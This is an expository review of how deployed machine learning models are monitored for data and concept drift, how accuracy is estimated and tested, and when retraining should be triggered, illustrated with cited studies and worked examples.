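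The proof requires that all of P(X) stay the same, including the relationships between features, and that the monitor have no other information about the correct answers. Customer complaints, for example, are partial labels that could reveal the problem.

Real events often change the inputs and the correct answers together. In *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) think this makes input drift a sensible proxy when labels are late. But they illustrate its limits with a model that uses customers' age and recent page visits to predict who will leave a web shop. A campaign aimed at young people changes the age distribution, but the model's rule still works. Then a competitor's campaign draws young customers away. They visit fewer pages, and the rule no longer works for them. Both events cause input drift, so measuring input drift alone doesn't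 show which one harmed the model.

### Shifts that do no harm

Rabanser and colleagues tested shift detectors on images. With 10,000 current images, the best detector, which used class probabilities, found 79% of shifts. KS tests on the raw pixels or on compressed versions of the images found between 63% and 77%, and a test that used only the predicted class found 57%. The size of the shift mattered more when data were scarce. With 100 images, the best detector found 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones.

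They also found shifts that were easy to detect but harmless. With COIL-100, a dataset of photographs of 100 objects from different angles, they used angles from 0° to 175° as reference data and the rest as current data. The detectors flagged the change, but it did not hurt the classifier's accuracy. They also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although the split is supposed to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but this shift was harmless too.

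They proposed a procedure that uses a few labels to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. An engineer trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, takes the current cases it is most confident are new, and has someone label them. If the deployed model does badly on these cases, the shift is probably harmful. They report that this approximated accuracy well with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the sample had cases.

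This procedure checks the most unusual cases, so it can exaggerate the damage. If group A shrinks to 60% in the shop example, the cases that look newest are new customers. The model gets 80% of them right, but its overall accuracy is 89%. The procedure also can't find pure concept drift, because the old-or-new classifier has nothing to detect. The experiments don't cover this case, since none of the simulated shifts was meant to change an image's correct label.

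Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, also found that visible changes can be harmless. They trained a network on clean MNIST digits and tested it on digits that were blurred, moved within the frame or overlaid with a zigzag. Only moving the digits consistently hurt the network's performance, though this is arguably the change that would bother a person least. In another experiment, they added three strengths of fog to small color photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently hurt performance.

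They also tested a conformal test martingale, a method for detecting any change in the distribution of the data. In one simulation, the share of positive cases rose slowly from 10% to 45% without substantially hurting the model's performance. In another, the share rose from 50% to 85% and the model got substantially worse. The method behaved similarly in both, even though they had given it the true labels and a score designed to reflect the model's errors.

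### How often deployed models decay

Corrupted images are weak evidence of how often real models get worse. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied this with 32 datasets covering several years of weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They trained four common types of model on each dataset, making 128 combinations. In each simulation, they picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year of data, and tested it on data from a random later time. They divided the model's mean squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training. They ran 20,000 of these simulations and found degradation in 91% of the combinations.

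People often cite this figure as evidence that nearly all models decay, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The paper doesn't state how much worse a model had to get to count as degraded. The combinations also overlap a lot, since 26 of the 32 datasets are about airports or shares. For shares, part of the increase may come from using mean squared error, which quadruples if a share price doubles and the model's percentage errors stay the same.

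On the same weather data, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated, while a linear model stayed accurate. A drift score computed on the inputs would be identical for both models, so it couldn't show which one was failing. One hospital dataset drifted downward for years with almost no effect on a model's error. Some errors also rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, so a model could seem to decay and then recover.

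Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone can't explain model failures or be used to decide when to check a model. Their results support this, although they report no drift scores and chose datasets without abrupt changes. Drift alarms may work better when the data change suddenly.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud detection models through four successive periods and found that their F1 scores fell by 24% to 30% between the first and the last. F1 combines the share of frauds a model catches with the share of its fraud warnings that are correct. The largest drop came as the fraud rate fell from 3.49% to 3.13%, a change with a PSI of only about 0.0004. If a model still caught the same share of frauds and flagged the same share of honest payments, this change would lower F1 by at most about 10%. Unless the fraud rate moved much more in other periods, most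 of the decline in F1 came from something other than the fraud rate.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records that had not drifted. With a PSI threshold of 0.2, the monitor raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, and almost never with 250 or more. This fits the effect of sample size on PSI.

His results for other tests are harder to trust. The KS monitor raised alarms on an average of fewer than 0.5 of the 30 days, but even a single test at the 5% level should raise them on about 1.5. He writes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, yet the numbers in his tables are the same with and without it. He also simulated real drift by shifting people's ages by up to 20 years, but he checked only whether the detectors raised an alarm, not whether a model became less accurate.

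*A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) connects alarms to performance more directly. It rewards a detector for a correct alarm according to how much retraining would improve the model's F1, and penalizes an alarm when retraining would improve it little. This discourages alarms about harmless shifts. However, a model can also get worse in ways that retraining can't repair. If a sensor becomes noisier, every possible model may get worse, and a correct warning would count as a false alarm.

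### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy directly when labels are missing. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is correct in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%.

In the shop example, suppose the model reports 95% confidence for returning customers (group A) and 80% for new ones. When group A grows, average confidence rises to 94.25%, which matches the new accuracy. When group A shrinks, average confidence falls to 89%, which again matches. But when the correct answers change in group A, average confidence stays at 92% while accuracy falls to 76%. As the proof requires, the estimate is right under covariate shift but does not reflect concept drift at all.

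Calibration on average isn't enough, even for covariate shift. A model that reported 92% confidence for every customer would be calibrated on average at deployment if it was right 92% of the time. If group A then shrank to 60% of customers, the model would still report 92% confidence, although its accuracy had fallen to 89%. The method therefore requires the model to be calibrated within each group whose share might change. It also requires P(Y|X) to stay fixed.

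An engineer can't check the second condition without new labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) write in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that the calibration assumptions behind fully unlabeled monitoring are hard to validate, and that such methods usually need many cases. In one test, they gradually added noise to images, and a classifier's average error passed the allowed limit at step 600. The methods that used labels raised an alarm, but a method that used none still had not done so when the experiment ended some time later.

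### Testing for harm with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend testing for an increase in the model's risk, or average loss, which is what engineers care about. If every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right answer as 0, the risk is the error rate.

Their test starts with labeled data from before deployment, which it uses to calculate U, an upper bound on the model's original risk. As new labels arrive, the software updates L, a lower bound on the current risk. It raises an alarm when:

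L > U + ε

where ε is the increase the engineers are willing to tolerate. In one of their simulations with 1,000 labeled cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With the same allowance, the shop model's original error of 8% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would sound once L passed 15.5%.

The lower bound has to remain valid however often the software checks it. In a simulation, an ordinary confidence bound with a 10% false alarm rate kept to that rate when checked once, but went well above it when checked after every new case. The paper's method uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds designed to all hold at the same time. This limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to a chosen value, δ.

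This guarantee doesn't assume covariate shift or label shift. It requires true labels, which can arrive late, and a loss with a known maximum. Classification error has a known maximum, but financial losses may not.

When the data keep changing, the test tracks the average risk since deployment, so it can be slow to detect a rise in errors. Suppose the shop model handles 1,000 labeled cases with 8% errors before the correct answers change and its error rate rises to 24%. Even with no statistical uncertainty, the average takes about 455 more cases to pass 13%, the original error plus the tolerance. If the change comes after 10,000 cases at 8% errors, it takes about 4,550 more.

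Engineers can avoid this by starting a new test at each point in time and raising an alarm when any test detects an increase. The guarantee is then weaker, because a false alarm will eventually happen, but the average wait for one is at least 1/δ cases, or 1,000 cases when δ = 0.001. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method and shows that the expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows.

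Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by having another model guess the missing ones. Suppose the error rate on a large set of unlabeled cases is 10% when measured against the guessed labels. On a small set with true labels, the error rate is 9% against the guesses but 15% against the true labels. The method adds this 6-point difference to the 10% and estimates the error rate at 16%. Bad guesses don't bias the estimate, but they make it noisier and delay the alarm.

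The method saved only about 40 labels in their image test, which had 1 labeled and 15 unlabeled images at each step. It raised the alarm at around step 760, compared with step 800 for a test that used only the labeled images. They also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which would be high for many companies.

A team can also **label a small random sample** at regular intervals. Suppose the shop checked 100 random predictions and raised an alarm at 14 or more errors. If accuracy were still 92%, the chance of a false alarm would be about 3%. If accuracy had fallen to 76%, the shop would raise the alarm more than 99% of the time. It would need far more labels, about 1,200, to detect a fall from 92% to 90% four times out of five with a 5% false alarm rate.

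This works for any kind of drift, as long as the sample is random and the labels are correct. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting degradation, describes performance measures as clear and direct. But because they depend on labels, it considers them better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring.

A team can't always buy these labels, however. A person can label a photograph in seconds, but nobody can know today whether a customer will pay next month. If the shop refuses credit to some customers, it will never find out whether they would have paid, and the labels it does collect won't come from a random sample.

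### What drift scores are still useful for

The best argument for drift monitoring is that it finds broken data pipelines. Huyen writes in her lecture notes that a large percentage of the apparent shifts on monitoring dashboards come from internal errors. Her examples include missing values filled in incorrectly, features computed differently in training and production, the wrong model version deployed, and bugs in an app's interface that force users to change their behavior.

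An alarm about such an error is useful even if nothing has changed in the outside world, and it can arrive long before the labels. If a data feed starts sending prices in cents instead of euros, a drift monitor can flag it the same day, while the shop might wait weeks to see which bills go unpaid.

A simple range check would also catch the values in cents, though, and would show the engineer what was wrong. Drift scores add the most to such checks when each value is plausible on its own, such as when a bug gives half of all customers the average age.

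Drift scores can also help engineers find the cause after accuracy has fallen. If labels show that the shop's model is 89% accurate, and group A has shrunk to 60% of customers, the change in customer mix explains the whole drop in accuracy. If accuracy is 76% and none of the inputs has drifted, the correct answers have probably changed, and a broken pipeline is unlikely. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) combines both kinds of evidence in a method called TRIPODD, which tests whether the model's risk has changed and relates the change to particular features.

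Without labels, the engineer needs information from outside the model to interpret a drift alarm. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert about a sudden fall in page visits by younger users. A campaign aimed at older shoppers might have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer can wait. A competitor's sale might have changed how younger users behave, which calls for a new model. Or a change in the data format might have corrupted the feature, in which case the pipeline needs repair. To tell which of these happened, the engineer has to check error logs, marketing schedules and market news.

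Judging whether drift has harmed a model takes knowledge that the person on call often lacks. In a 2024 paper, Leest and his colleagues cite interviews in which engineers described alert fatigue and difficulty knowing when to act. They propose that experts describe likely events in advance, including how each would change the features and whether it would harm the model. When drift occurs, software compares the new data with these descriptions and suggests a cause. In simulations, the software identified events more accurately when the experts' estimates were close to the truth, or when experts with poor estimates had said they were unsure. The researchers had not tested it with working engineers, and it can't recognize an event that no expert has described.

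## When do the books tell engineers to retrain?

Most of these texts recommend retraining a model when its performance declines. In *Engineering MLOps*, Raj (2021) writes that if a changing environment has made a model's predictions worse, the solution is to retrain it on data that represent the current situation. Software can start the retraining, or a person can start it by hand, in which case he holds the product owner or quality assurance manager responsible. The texts often say less about when to retrain than about how to detect drift. Packt's *Model Drift Detection and Retraining*, a book chapter about Databricks, lists five topics, all of which concern monitoring or drift.

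### Four kinds of trigger

A retraining trigger is a rule for when to train a model again. Böther, Robroek and colleagues (2023), in *Modyn*, describe a platform for training models repeatedly on growing datasets. It supports four kinds of trigger:

- A time trigger starts a retraining at fixed intervals, such as every Monday.
- An amount trigger starts one after a set number of new cases, such as 10,000 payments.
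- A performance trigger starts one when accuracy on recent labeled cases falls below a threshold.
- A drift trigger starts one when the drift score for recent inputs exceeds a threshold.

Time and amount triggers both fire at regular intervals when data arrive at a steady rate. If traffic doubles before Christmas, an amount trigger fires twice as often, while a time trigger stays on schedule. Performance triggers need labels and are sensitive to the threshold. When Böther and colleagues trained a model to sort about 2 million scientific paper titles into 172 subjects, a threshold of 75% caused 154 retrainings and a threshold of 70% caused 12.

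The simplest drift trigger is a few lines of code that start a retraining job if the latest drift score is above a limit such as 0.2. The job first selects training data, which can be everything collected so far, a recent window, or only the cases since the last retraining. Using less data saves computing power and may reduce accuracy only slightly. On school yearbook photographs from 1930 to 2013, Böther and colleagues' best selection method reached an average accuracy of 91.4% with half of the photographs, compared with 92.3% with all of them.

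The software then trains a candidate model, from scratch or by continuing from the current one, and tests it on recent labeled data held out from training. If the candidate passes, the software releases it, often to a small share of users at first. MLflow advises teams to plan these steps in advance, including which data to collect after a drift alert and which checks a new model must pass.

### Huyen's four stages

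Huyen covers retraining in chapter 9 of *Designing Machine Learning Systems*, *Continual Learning and Test in Production*. She considers continual learning, or regularly updating a deployed model, largely an infrastructure problem, and sets out a four-stage plan.

At the first stage, engineers retrain by hand and from scratch, usually only when the model is doing more harm than good and somebody has time. At the second, a script runs the whole process on a schedule. At the third, the script continues training the existing model on new data instead of starting again, which takes much less data and computing power. Triggers replace the fixed schedule only at the fourth stage. Huyen lists the same four kinds of trigger as Böther and colleagues. She cautions that the hard part of using a drift trigger is determining which changes matter, and that a monitor with many false alarms will trigger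 far more updates than necessary.

MLflow goes straight to the fourth stage, telling readers to set thresholds that "fire retraining jobs rather than just sending emails". It presents the move from schedules to drift triggers as the key change in pipeline design. It also claims that trigger-based retraining beats fixed schedules, but offers no evidence.

### How often to retrain

Huyen writes that almost every machine learning engineer she has met has asked her how often to retrain. She suggests measuring how much fresher data improve a model. An engineer could train one model on data from January to June, a second on April to September and a third on June to November, then test all three on data from December. If the model with the oldest data does much worse than the others, the engineer shouldn't let the training data get that old before retraining. Böther and colleagues cite a large gain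 at the food delivery company Grubhub, whose purchase rate rose by 20% when it retrained daily instead of weekly.

An engineer also has to consider the price of a retraining. Suppose that a model loses value at a rate that grows by $1,000 a week each week, so that t weeks after a retraining the company is losing $1,000 × t per week. Over T weeks, the losses add up to $500 × T². If a retraining costs $5,000 and restores the model fully, the average weekly cost in dollars is:

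500T + 5000/T

The first term grows with the time between retrainings and the second shrinks. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, at T = √10, or about 3.2 weeks. The cost is then about $3,160 a week. In general, the best period is √(2c/g), where c is the price of a retraining and g is the weekly growth in the rate of loss. If retraining became four times as expensive, the company should retrain half as often. The exact period doesn't matter much here, since anything from two to five weeks costs at most 11% more than the minimum.

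Often, retraining removes only part of the loss, and the best schedule then depends on what happens to the rest. Each retraining might remove half of the accumulated loss, including any left over from earlier rounds, perhaps because half of the training data are still old. After several rounds, the rate of loss settles at $1,000 × T per week just after a retraining and $2,000 × T just before the next. The average weekly cost becomes 1500T + 5000/T, which is lowest at about 1.8 weeks, so the company should retrain more often than it would if each retraining removed all the loss.

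Alternatively, retraining may be unable to repair half of the loss, for example because a worn sensor has made the data noisier. That half costs the same under any schedule. Retraining can prevent only $500 of the weekly growth, so the part of the cost that depends on the schedule is 250T + 5000/T. This is lowest when T is about 4.5 weeks, so the company should retrain less often.

| Weeks between retrainings | Full repair | Each retraining removes half of the built-up loss | Half of the loss is beyond repair |
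|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,500 | $6,500 | $5,250 |
| 2 | $3,500 | $5,500 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $3,167 | $6,167 | $2,417 |
| 4 | $3,250 | $7,250 | $2,250 |
| 5 | $3,500 | $8,500 | $2,250 |
| 6 | $3,833 | $9,833 | $2,333 |

The table shows average weekly costs, and its last column leaves out the loss that no retraining can prevent.

These calculations assume a steady decline. If nothing changed for a year, a company that retrained every three weeks would spend about $85,000 for no benefit. The best argument for using a trigger is that it would save all of that money if it correctly never fired.

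### Testing the new model in production

Huyen argues that a fixed test set isn't enough to evaluate a model that engineers have retrained to keep up with a changing environment. She recommends also testing the model in production, with live data.

In a **shadow deployment**, the new model receives every request alongside the old one, but users see only the old model's answers. This is safe, but it roughly doubles the computation needed for predictions and can't show how users would respond to the new model. For instance, if the shop's new payment model would accept a customer whom the old one refuses, the shop still has no payment to check.

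In an **A/B test**, the company randomly assigns each user to the old or new model and compares results, such as sales or unpaid bills. In a **canary release**, it sends a small share of traffic to the new model, increases the share if the model does well, and otherwise goes back to the old one.

A canary can reject good models as well as bad ones. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, simulated one in which a new model handled 20% of cases until 300 of them had labels, then all cases until 600 had labels. The new model permanently replaced the old one only if it was more accurate by a modest statistical margin. When they counted each retraining as equal to one wrong prediction, adding this canary to a policy that retrained after drift made overall results worse on 11 of 13 datasets, because the canary rejected many models that would have been improvements.

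Small samples are part of the difficulty. If two models are both 92% accurate and each handles a separate group of 300 customers, their measured accuracies will typically differ by about 2 percentage points by chance.

### Objections to retraining on a drift alarm

A drift trigger wastes money when the drift is harmless. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives an example in which the best policy is not to retrain, because the data drift but the cases the model has to classify stay far from its decision boundary, the line at which its answer changes.

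*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found something similar in a dataset of 590,000 online payments. KS tests comparing the earlier and later halves flagged 190 of 428 features at p < 0.001, but fraud detection did not get consistently worse.

A trigger based on inputs can also miss concept drift. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) tested a trigger based on entropy. On synthetic, financial and web traffic data, models retrained when the trigger fired predicted nearly as well as models retrained daily, with far fewer retrainings (only 15% as many on the synthetic data). On heart recordings, where the relationship between the recordings and their labels changed, they did much worse than models retrained daily.

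If the drift comes from a bug in the data pipeline, retraining can make matters worse. When a price feed switches from euros to cents, as in the earlier example, a drift trigger retrains the model on the faulty data. The new model learns that an ordinary order costs 5,000, and it passes its tests because the test data come from the same feed. When an engineer repairs the feed, the model treats a €50 order as a 50-cent order. The drift score jumps again, and the software retrains the model again.

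MLflow warns that retraining a model to fix a data format bug wastes computing power and delays the real fix. But it also suggests using an alert's severity to choose between retraining, opening a ticket and calling an engineer. Engineers can't tell the cause from the severity, and a switch from euros to cents would probably produce a higher drift score than most changes in shopping habits.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy designed to limit this danger, using flight data that they had corrupted too subtly for their data checks to catch. Although the policy could reject a model trained on bad data, it scored about 25,800 fewer correct predictions, after subtracting costs, than simply retraining after drift. This is weak evidence about corrupted data, because the gap was about 28,700 on the same flight data without the corruption. The corruption also lasted until the end of the data,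 so a model that had learned the faulty format never received data from a repaired feed.

After a correct drift alarm, a team still needs labels to retrain. In Sadeghian and colleagues' simulations, labels arrived 800 cases late, and their policy required labels for 70% of a 2,700-case training window before retraining. Collecting them took about 2,690 cases from the start of the drift, and the canary took another 3,700. A team with enough labels to retrain can also measure the model's accuracy directly, so an early alarm may not lead to earlier retraining.

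### When a model shapes its own training data

Retraining can also reinforce a model's mistakes even when the pipeline is working properly. In a degenerate feedback loop, a model's outputs influence the feedback it receives, and engineers then train the next model on that feedback.

Suppose a music app recommends two songs that people like equally. Users click on whichever song is listed first 10% of the time, and on the second song 5% of the time. The model happens to list song A first, so A gets twice as many clicks as song B. A new model trained on these clicks predicts that A is twice as popular and keeps it first, so the predictions match the clicks and the data don't drift. Neither a performance trigger nor a drift trigger would reveal the problem, and retraining more often would only repeat it.

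The app can break the loop by randomizing the order for some users. If 500 users see A first and 500 see B first, each song gets about 75 clicks, which shows they are equally popular. Engineers can also give the model each song's position as an input, but this works only if songs sometimes appear in different positions.

The shop's refusals of credit can create a similar loop if its model wrongly distrusts a group of customers.

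### Do drift triggers beat a schedule?

Retraining when drift is detected doesn't reliably work better than retraining on a fixed schedule. Schedules do well when retraining takes few resources, while drift triggers look better when it takes many or when the data rarely change. Many studies use ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which compares older and newer values in a window and signals a change when their averages differ by more than chance would explain. Researchers often apply ADWIN to the model's errors, so they are testing a performance trigger that needs labels rather than the input monitoring that the books emphasize.

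Dasari ran 3,933 simulations on synthetic data, network traffic and loans, in which each policy could retrain up to 5, 10 or 20 times. This table shows accuracy after the drift began on the synthetic data, for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings:

| | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-rate threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
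| ADWIN on errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error-rate trigger often used up its retrainings on noise before the drift began, while ADWIN often failed to respond to gradual drift. The triggers did better than the schedule when the data kept switching between two patterns, but Dasari found no statistically significant advantage. When the model instead learned a little from every new case, no policy was meaningfully better than never retraining.

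These simulations favored the schedule, because a policy gained nothing by retraining less often than it was allowed to. Dasari also used a simple linear model and assumed that labels arrived immediately, which would be unrealistic for loans.

Sadeghian and colleagues did include a penalty for each retraining, measured in wrong predictions. They compared a schedule that retrained every 2,700 cases with an ADWIN trigger on 13 datasets, eight of them real. When the penalty was one wrong prediction, the schedule did better on seven datasets and the trigger on six. When it was 200, the trigger had the better average rank among the six policies they compared, at 3.15 against 4.00, but the difference was not statistically significant because it fell short of the required 2.09. On a poker dataset with almost no drift, the schedule led to 379 useless retrainings.

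Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compared drift detectors with a retraining schedule whose frequency they had tuned on earlier data. They added the cost of errors to the cost of retraining and averaged the total over a range of retraining prices. ADWIN, which here monitored the labels, cost between 0.4% and 6% less than the schedule on six of seven datasets and about 10% more on the seventh. At the same 5% setting, the two other detectors, including one based on the KS test, beat the schedule only on the two synthetic datasets.

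Their results also show a basic weakness of drift triggers. On electricity data, ADWIN retrained about once per trial whether retraining was cheap or expensive, because its rule ignores that cost. The best policy, chosen with perfect knowledge of the future, retrained 5.6 times on average when retraining was cheap and never when it was expensive. Regol and colleagues' own method forecasts the accuracy of current and future models and compares the likely costs of retraining and waiting. It had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets.

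Böther and colleagues ran a test closer to what the books teach, because their drift triggers used MMD on the inputs. On the yearbook photographs, one trigger retrained the model 14 times and reached 92.7% average accuracy, while retraining every year took 75 retrainings and reached 93.1%. A fixed schedule of every five years, or about 15 retrainings, reached 92.4%. The fixed schedule avoided almost as much retraining as the trigger did, and using drift to choose when to retrain added only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

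Studies that compare a trigger only with constant retraining can't separate these two effects. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that drift-triggered retraining was about as accurate as retraining at every interval. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) counts the retrainings avoided, but its baseline retrains on every batch, so a trigger can never retrain more often than the baseline.

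A fairer comparison gives the schedule as many retrainings as the method it is compared with. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) included such a schedule and reports that a learned retraining policy did better. *RCCDA* (2025) also reports that a policy for deciding when to update a model within a fixed resource budget gave better accuracy than its baselines. Both policies are more complex than an alarm at a fixed drift threshold.

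*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared a monitoring loop with periodic retraining on 60 data streams for each of three kinds of drift. The loop cost more than periodic retraining under two kinds of drift and less under the third. When retraining had a non-negligible cost, the loop was not detectably more expensive under any of them. The loop also cost less on streams without drift, where it never retrained and periodic retraining did so three times.

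A team could also retrain on a schedule and retrain again whenever it detects drift. The schedule would limit how long a model could go without an update if drift went undetected, but Dasari leaves such combinations to future work.

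## What do engineers taught this way count as a deployment failure?

In these texts, a deployment failure is usually a model that keeps running while its predictions become less accurate than its owners expected. In her lecture notes, Huyen defines failure more generally, as the violation of one or more expectations of a system. These include operational expectations (whether the software runs, how quickly it answers and how many requests it can handle) and performance expectations (whether its predictions are right).

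Her example is a service that translates English into French. It should return a translation within a second, and 99% of its translations should be accurate. If a user enters a sentence and gets nothing back, the service has failed. A single wrong translation isn't necessarily a failure, because the accuracy target allows for some errors, but the service has failed if users keep getting wrong translations.

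Engineers usually notice operational failures quickly because they come with a timeout, an error page or a crash. A wrong translation, however, looks just like a right one to somebody who can't read French. Huyen writes that people have used countless painfully wrong translations from Google Translate without realizing it, which is why machine learning systems are said to "fail silently". A bilingual reviewer would have to check about 800 random translations to have an 80% chance of noticing that accuracy had fallen from 99% to 98%, with a 5% false alarm rate.

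Reddi's chapter *ML Operations* makes silent failure even more central, calling it a defining characteristic of machine learning systems. A quiz question after the introduction asks students what the silent failure problem is. The answer that matches the text is a gradual decline in performance without noticeable alerts. The wrong answers include a sudden crash with error messages and a model that can't make predictions at all.

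This definition combines two properties that can occur separately. A failure is silent if it produces no error message, and gradual if it builds up over time. A price feed that switches from euros to cents causes a silent failure overnight, while a memory leak can build up for weeks and then crash a server. A student who learns that silent failures are gradual might look for slow changes in customers' habits when the cause is yesterday's software update.

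Reddi describes an unnamed retailer that didn't notice its recommendation model was failing because it monitored uptime instead of the model's performance. Sales ended up 5% lower than with the original system, and the company discovered the problem in a routine quarterly analysis. It could have found the problem sooner, without a drift score, by keeping the original system for a small random group of customers and comparing sales every week.

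The monitoring chapter of O'Reilly's *Reliable Machine Learning* defines monitoring more broadly, as providing data about how systems are performing. It defines observability as the property of software that lets people correctly infer its behavior from those data. Behavior can include much more than accuracy, but an engineer still has to decide which behavior is unacceptable.

### Where failures come from

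Huyen divides the causes of failure into those that could affect any software and those specific to machine learning. The last column of this table, which isn't hers, gives the result one would expect from a monitor that only compares inputs with the training data.

| Cause | Huyen's group | Likely effect on input drift scores |
|---|---|---|
| A software package that the system depends on breaks | Software | Usually none |
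| Someone deploys an old version of the model | Software | None, though predictions may change |
| Hardware fails or a server goes down | Software | Missing data |
| Errors in collecting or processing data | Machine learning | Often a rise |
| Poorly chosen training settings | Machine learning | None |
| Features computed differently in training and production | Machine learning | Usually a rise |
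| A shift in the data distribution | Machine learning | A rise, except under pure concept drift |
| Edge cases | Machine learning | Usually none |
| A degenerate feedback loop | Machine learning | Possibly none |

To show how common ordinary software problems are, Huyen cites a review by Daniel Papasian and Todd Underwood, two engineers at Google. In 2020, they looked at 96 cases from the previous 15 years in which a large machine learning pipeline at the company had broken. In 60 cases, or 62.5%, the cause was not directly related to machine learning. Most of the problems were in distributed systems, such as a scheduler error, or in the data pipeline, such as software joining data from different sources incorrectly.

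The review is useful evidence, but it covers one pipeline at an unusually large company. It also counts only failures that somebody noticed. A model's slow loss of accuracy is less likely to be noticed than a job that fails to run, so the review probably undercounts silent failures.

The boundary between Huyen's two groups is also unclear. Incorrectly joined data counted as an ordinary software problem in the Google review, but Huyen lists data processing problems as specific to machine learning. She also notes that a server might crash more often because machine learning needs more computing power. Another pair of engineers could get a different total from the same 96 cases. Huyen describes failures specific to machine learning as a small portion of all failures, although they account for 36 of these 96 cases. She thinks they may be more dangerous because they are hard to detect and fix,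 and she expects their share to grow as better tools prevent ordinary software failures.

The monitoring executive's estimate that human errors cause 80% of the drifts his service catches is much weaker evidence. Huyen doesn't name him or his company, or explain what he counts as a human error. The estimate also leaves out drifts the service missed. Mistakes such as a wrong unit are easy to detect because they often cause large, sudden changes. An input monitor can't detect pure concept drift. Human errors could therefore cause 80% of detected drifts but a much smaller share of all drifts.

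If the estimate is even roughly right, though, the right response to most drift alarms is to fix the data, the code or the configuration. A team that instead retrained its model after each of 100 alarms would be wrong to do so about 80 times.

### What the definition leaves open

Huyen's definition can cover any problem that violates an expectation somebody has set. Her examples include not only a gradual loss of accuracy but also edge cases, which are inputs so extreme that the model makes catastrophic mistakes. She distinguishes edge cases, on which the model does much worse than on other inputs, from outliers, which are simply unusual inputs.

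One of her examples is a customer service chatbot that usually gives reasonable answers but sometimes produces outrageously racist or sexist ones. She writes that no company could use it, because it would put the company's brand at risk. This problem doesn't show up in an average. If one answer in 10,000 is racist, a chatbot that gives a million answers a day produces 100 racist ones and still meets a target of 99% acceptable answers. The company needs a separate expectation for these answers and a way to find them.

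An expectation also needs a unit. In another example, Huyen imagines a self-driving car that is safe 99.99% of the time but could kill or permanently injure its passenger the other 0.01%. In a footnote, she calls this a bit safer than an average human driver, because there were 15.8 traffic deaths for every 100,000 licensed drivers as of 2019, or 0.0158%. But the figure for human drivers is a yearly rate. If the car's 0.01% is the risk per trip, a passenger who takes two trips a day has about a 7% chance of such an accident within a year.

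Other harms violate neither expectation for the translation service. If it translates a fraudster's scam letters accurately within a second, it has worked as intended. Expectations like these also don't protect people who don't use the system. For example, a navigation app can predict arrival times accurately while sending heavy traffic past a school.

Unauthorized actions are another gap in this view of failure. Most of the models in these books return a number or a category, so engineers have little reason to list actions the model must not take. But someone who connects a model to an email account or a payment system needs such a list, and an accuracy target can't replace it.

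A company can set expectations about all of these things, such as counting every translated scam letter as a failure. But the people who set the expectations usually work for the company, unlike the parents at the school. Even colleagues can disagree about whether a model works. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with groups of practitioners, in which data scientists often considered a model correct if its predictions matched the true rate in the population, such as 10% of cases. Business colleagues judged it by whether it met the organization's needs, such as triggering the desired number of actions. If a company wants to contact only 5% of its customers, the data scientists could consider a model that correctly flags 10% a success while their business colleagues consider it a failure.

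### What practitioners watch

Leest and his co-authors ran seven focus groups with 37 people from six organizations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Thirty-two were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and only two were business staff. The participants described real incidents, including how they had noticed each problem and found its cause.

In six of the seven sessions, teams tracked statistics about the model's predictions, such as the share of cases classified as positive. They used these as a general indicator of problems anywhere earlier in the system. Teams in only four sessions tracked outcomes, such as sales, customer satisfaction or prevented losses. Some teams could therefore see that their predictions had changed but didn't routinely measure whether the system was achieving its purpose.

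They may still have considered outcomes important. One participant said it was hard to attribute a change in business results to a change in the model, because the effects are small and many other things change at the same time. The system's actions can also hide the outcome, as when a shop refuses a customer credit and never learns whether the customer would have paid.

Teams in two sessions dealt with this by making predictions for a small group of cases without acting on them. Others couldn't, because of regulation or the risk of losing too much money. Leest and colleagues report only what people mentioned in a conversation of about an hour, so a team may have tracked outcomes without saying so.

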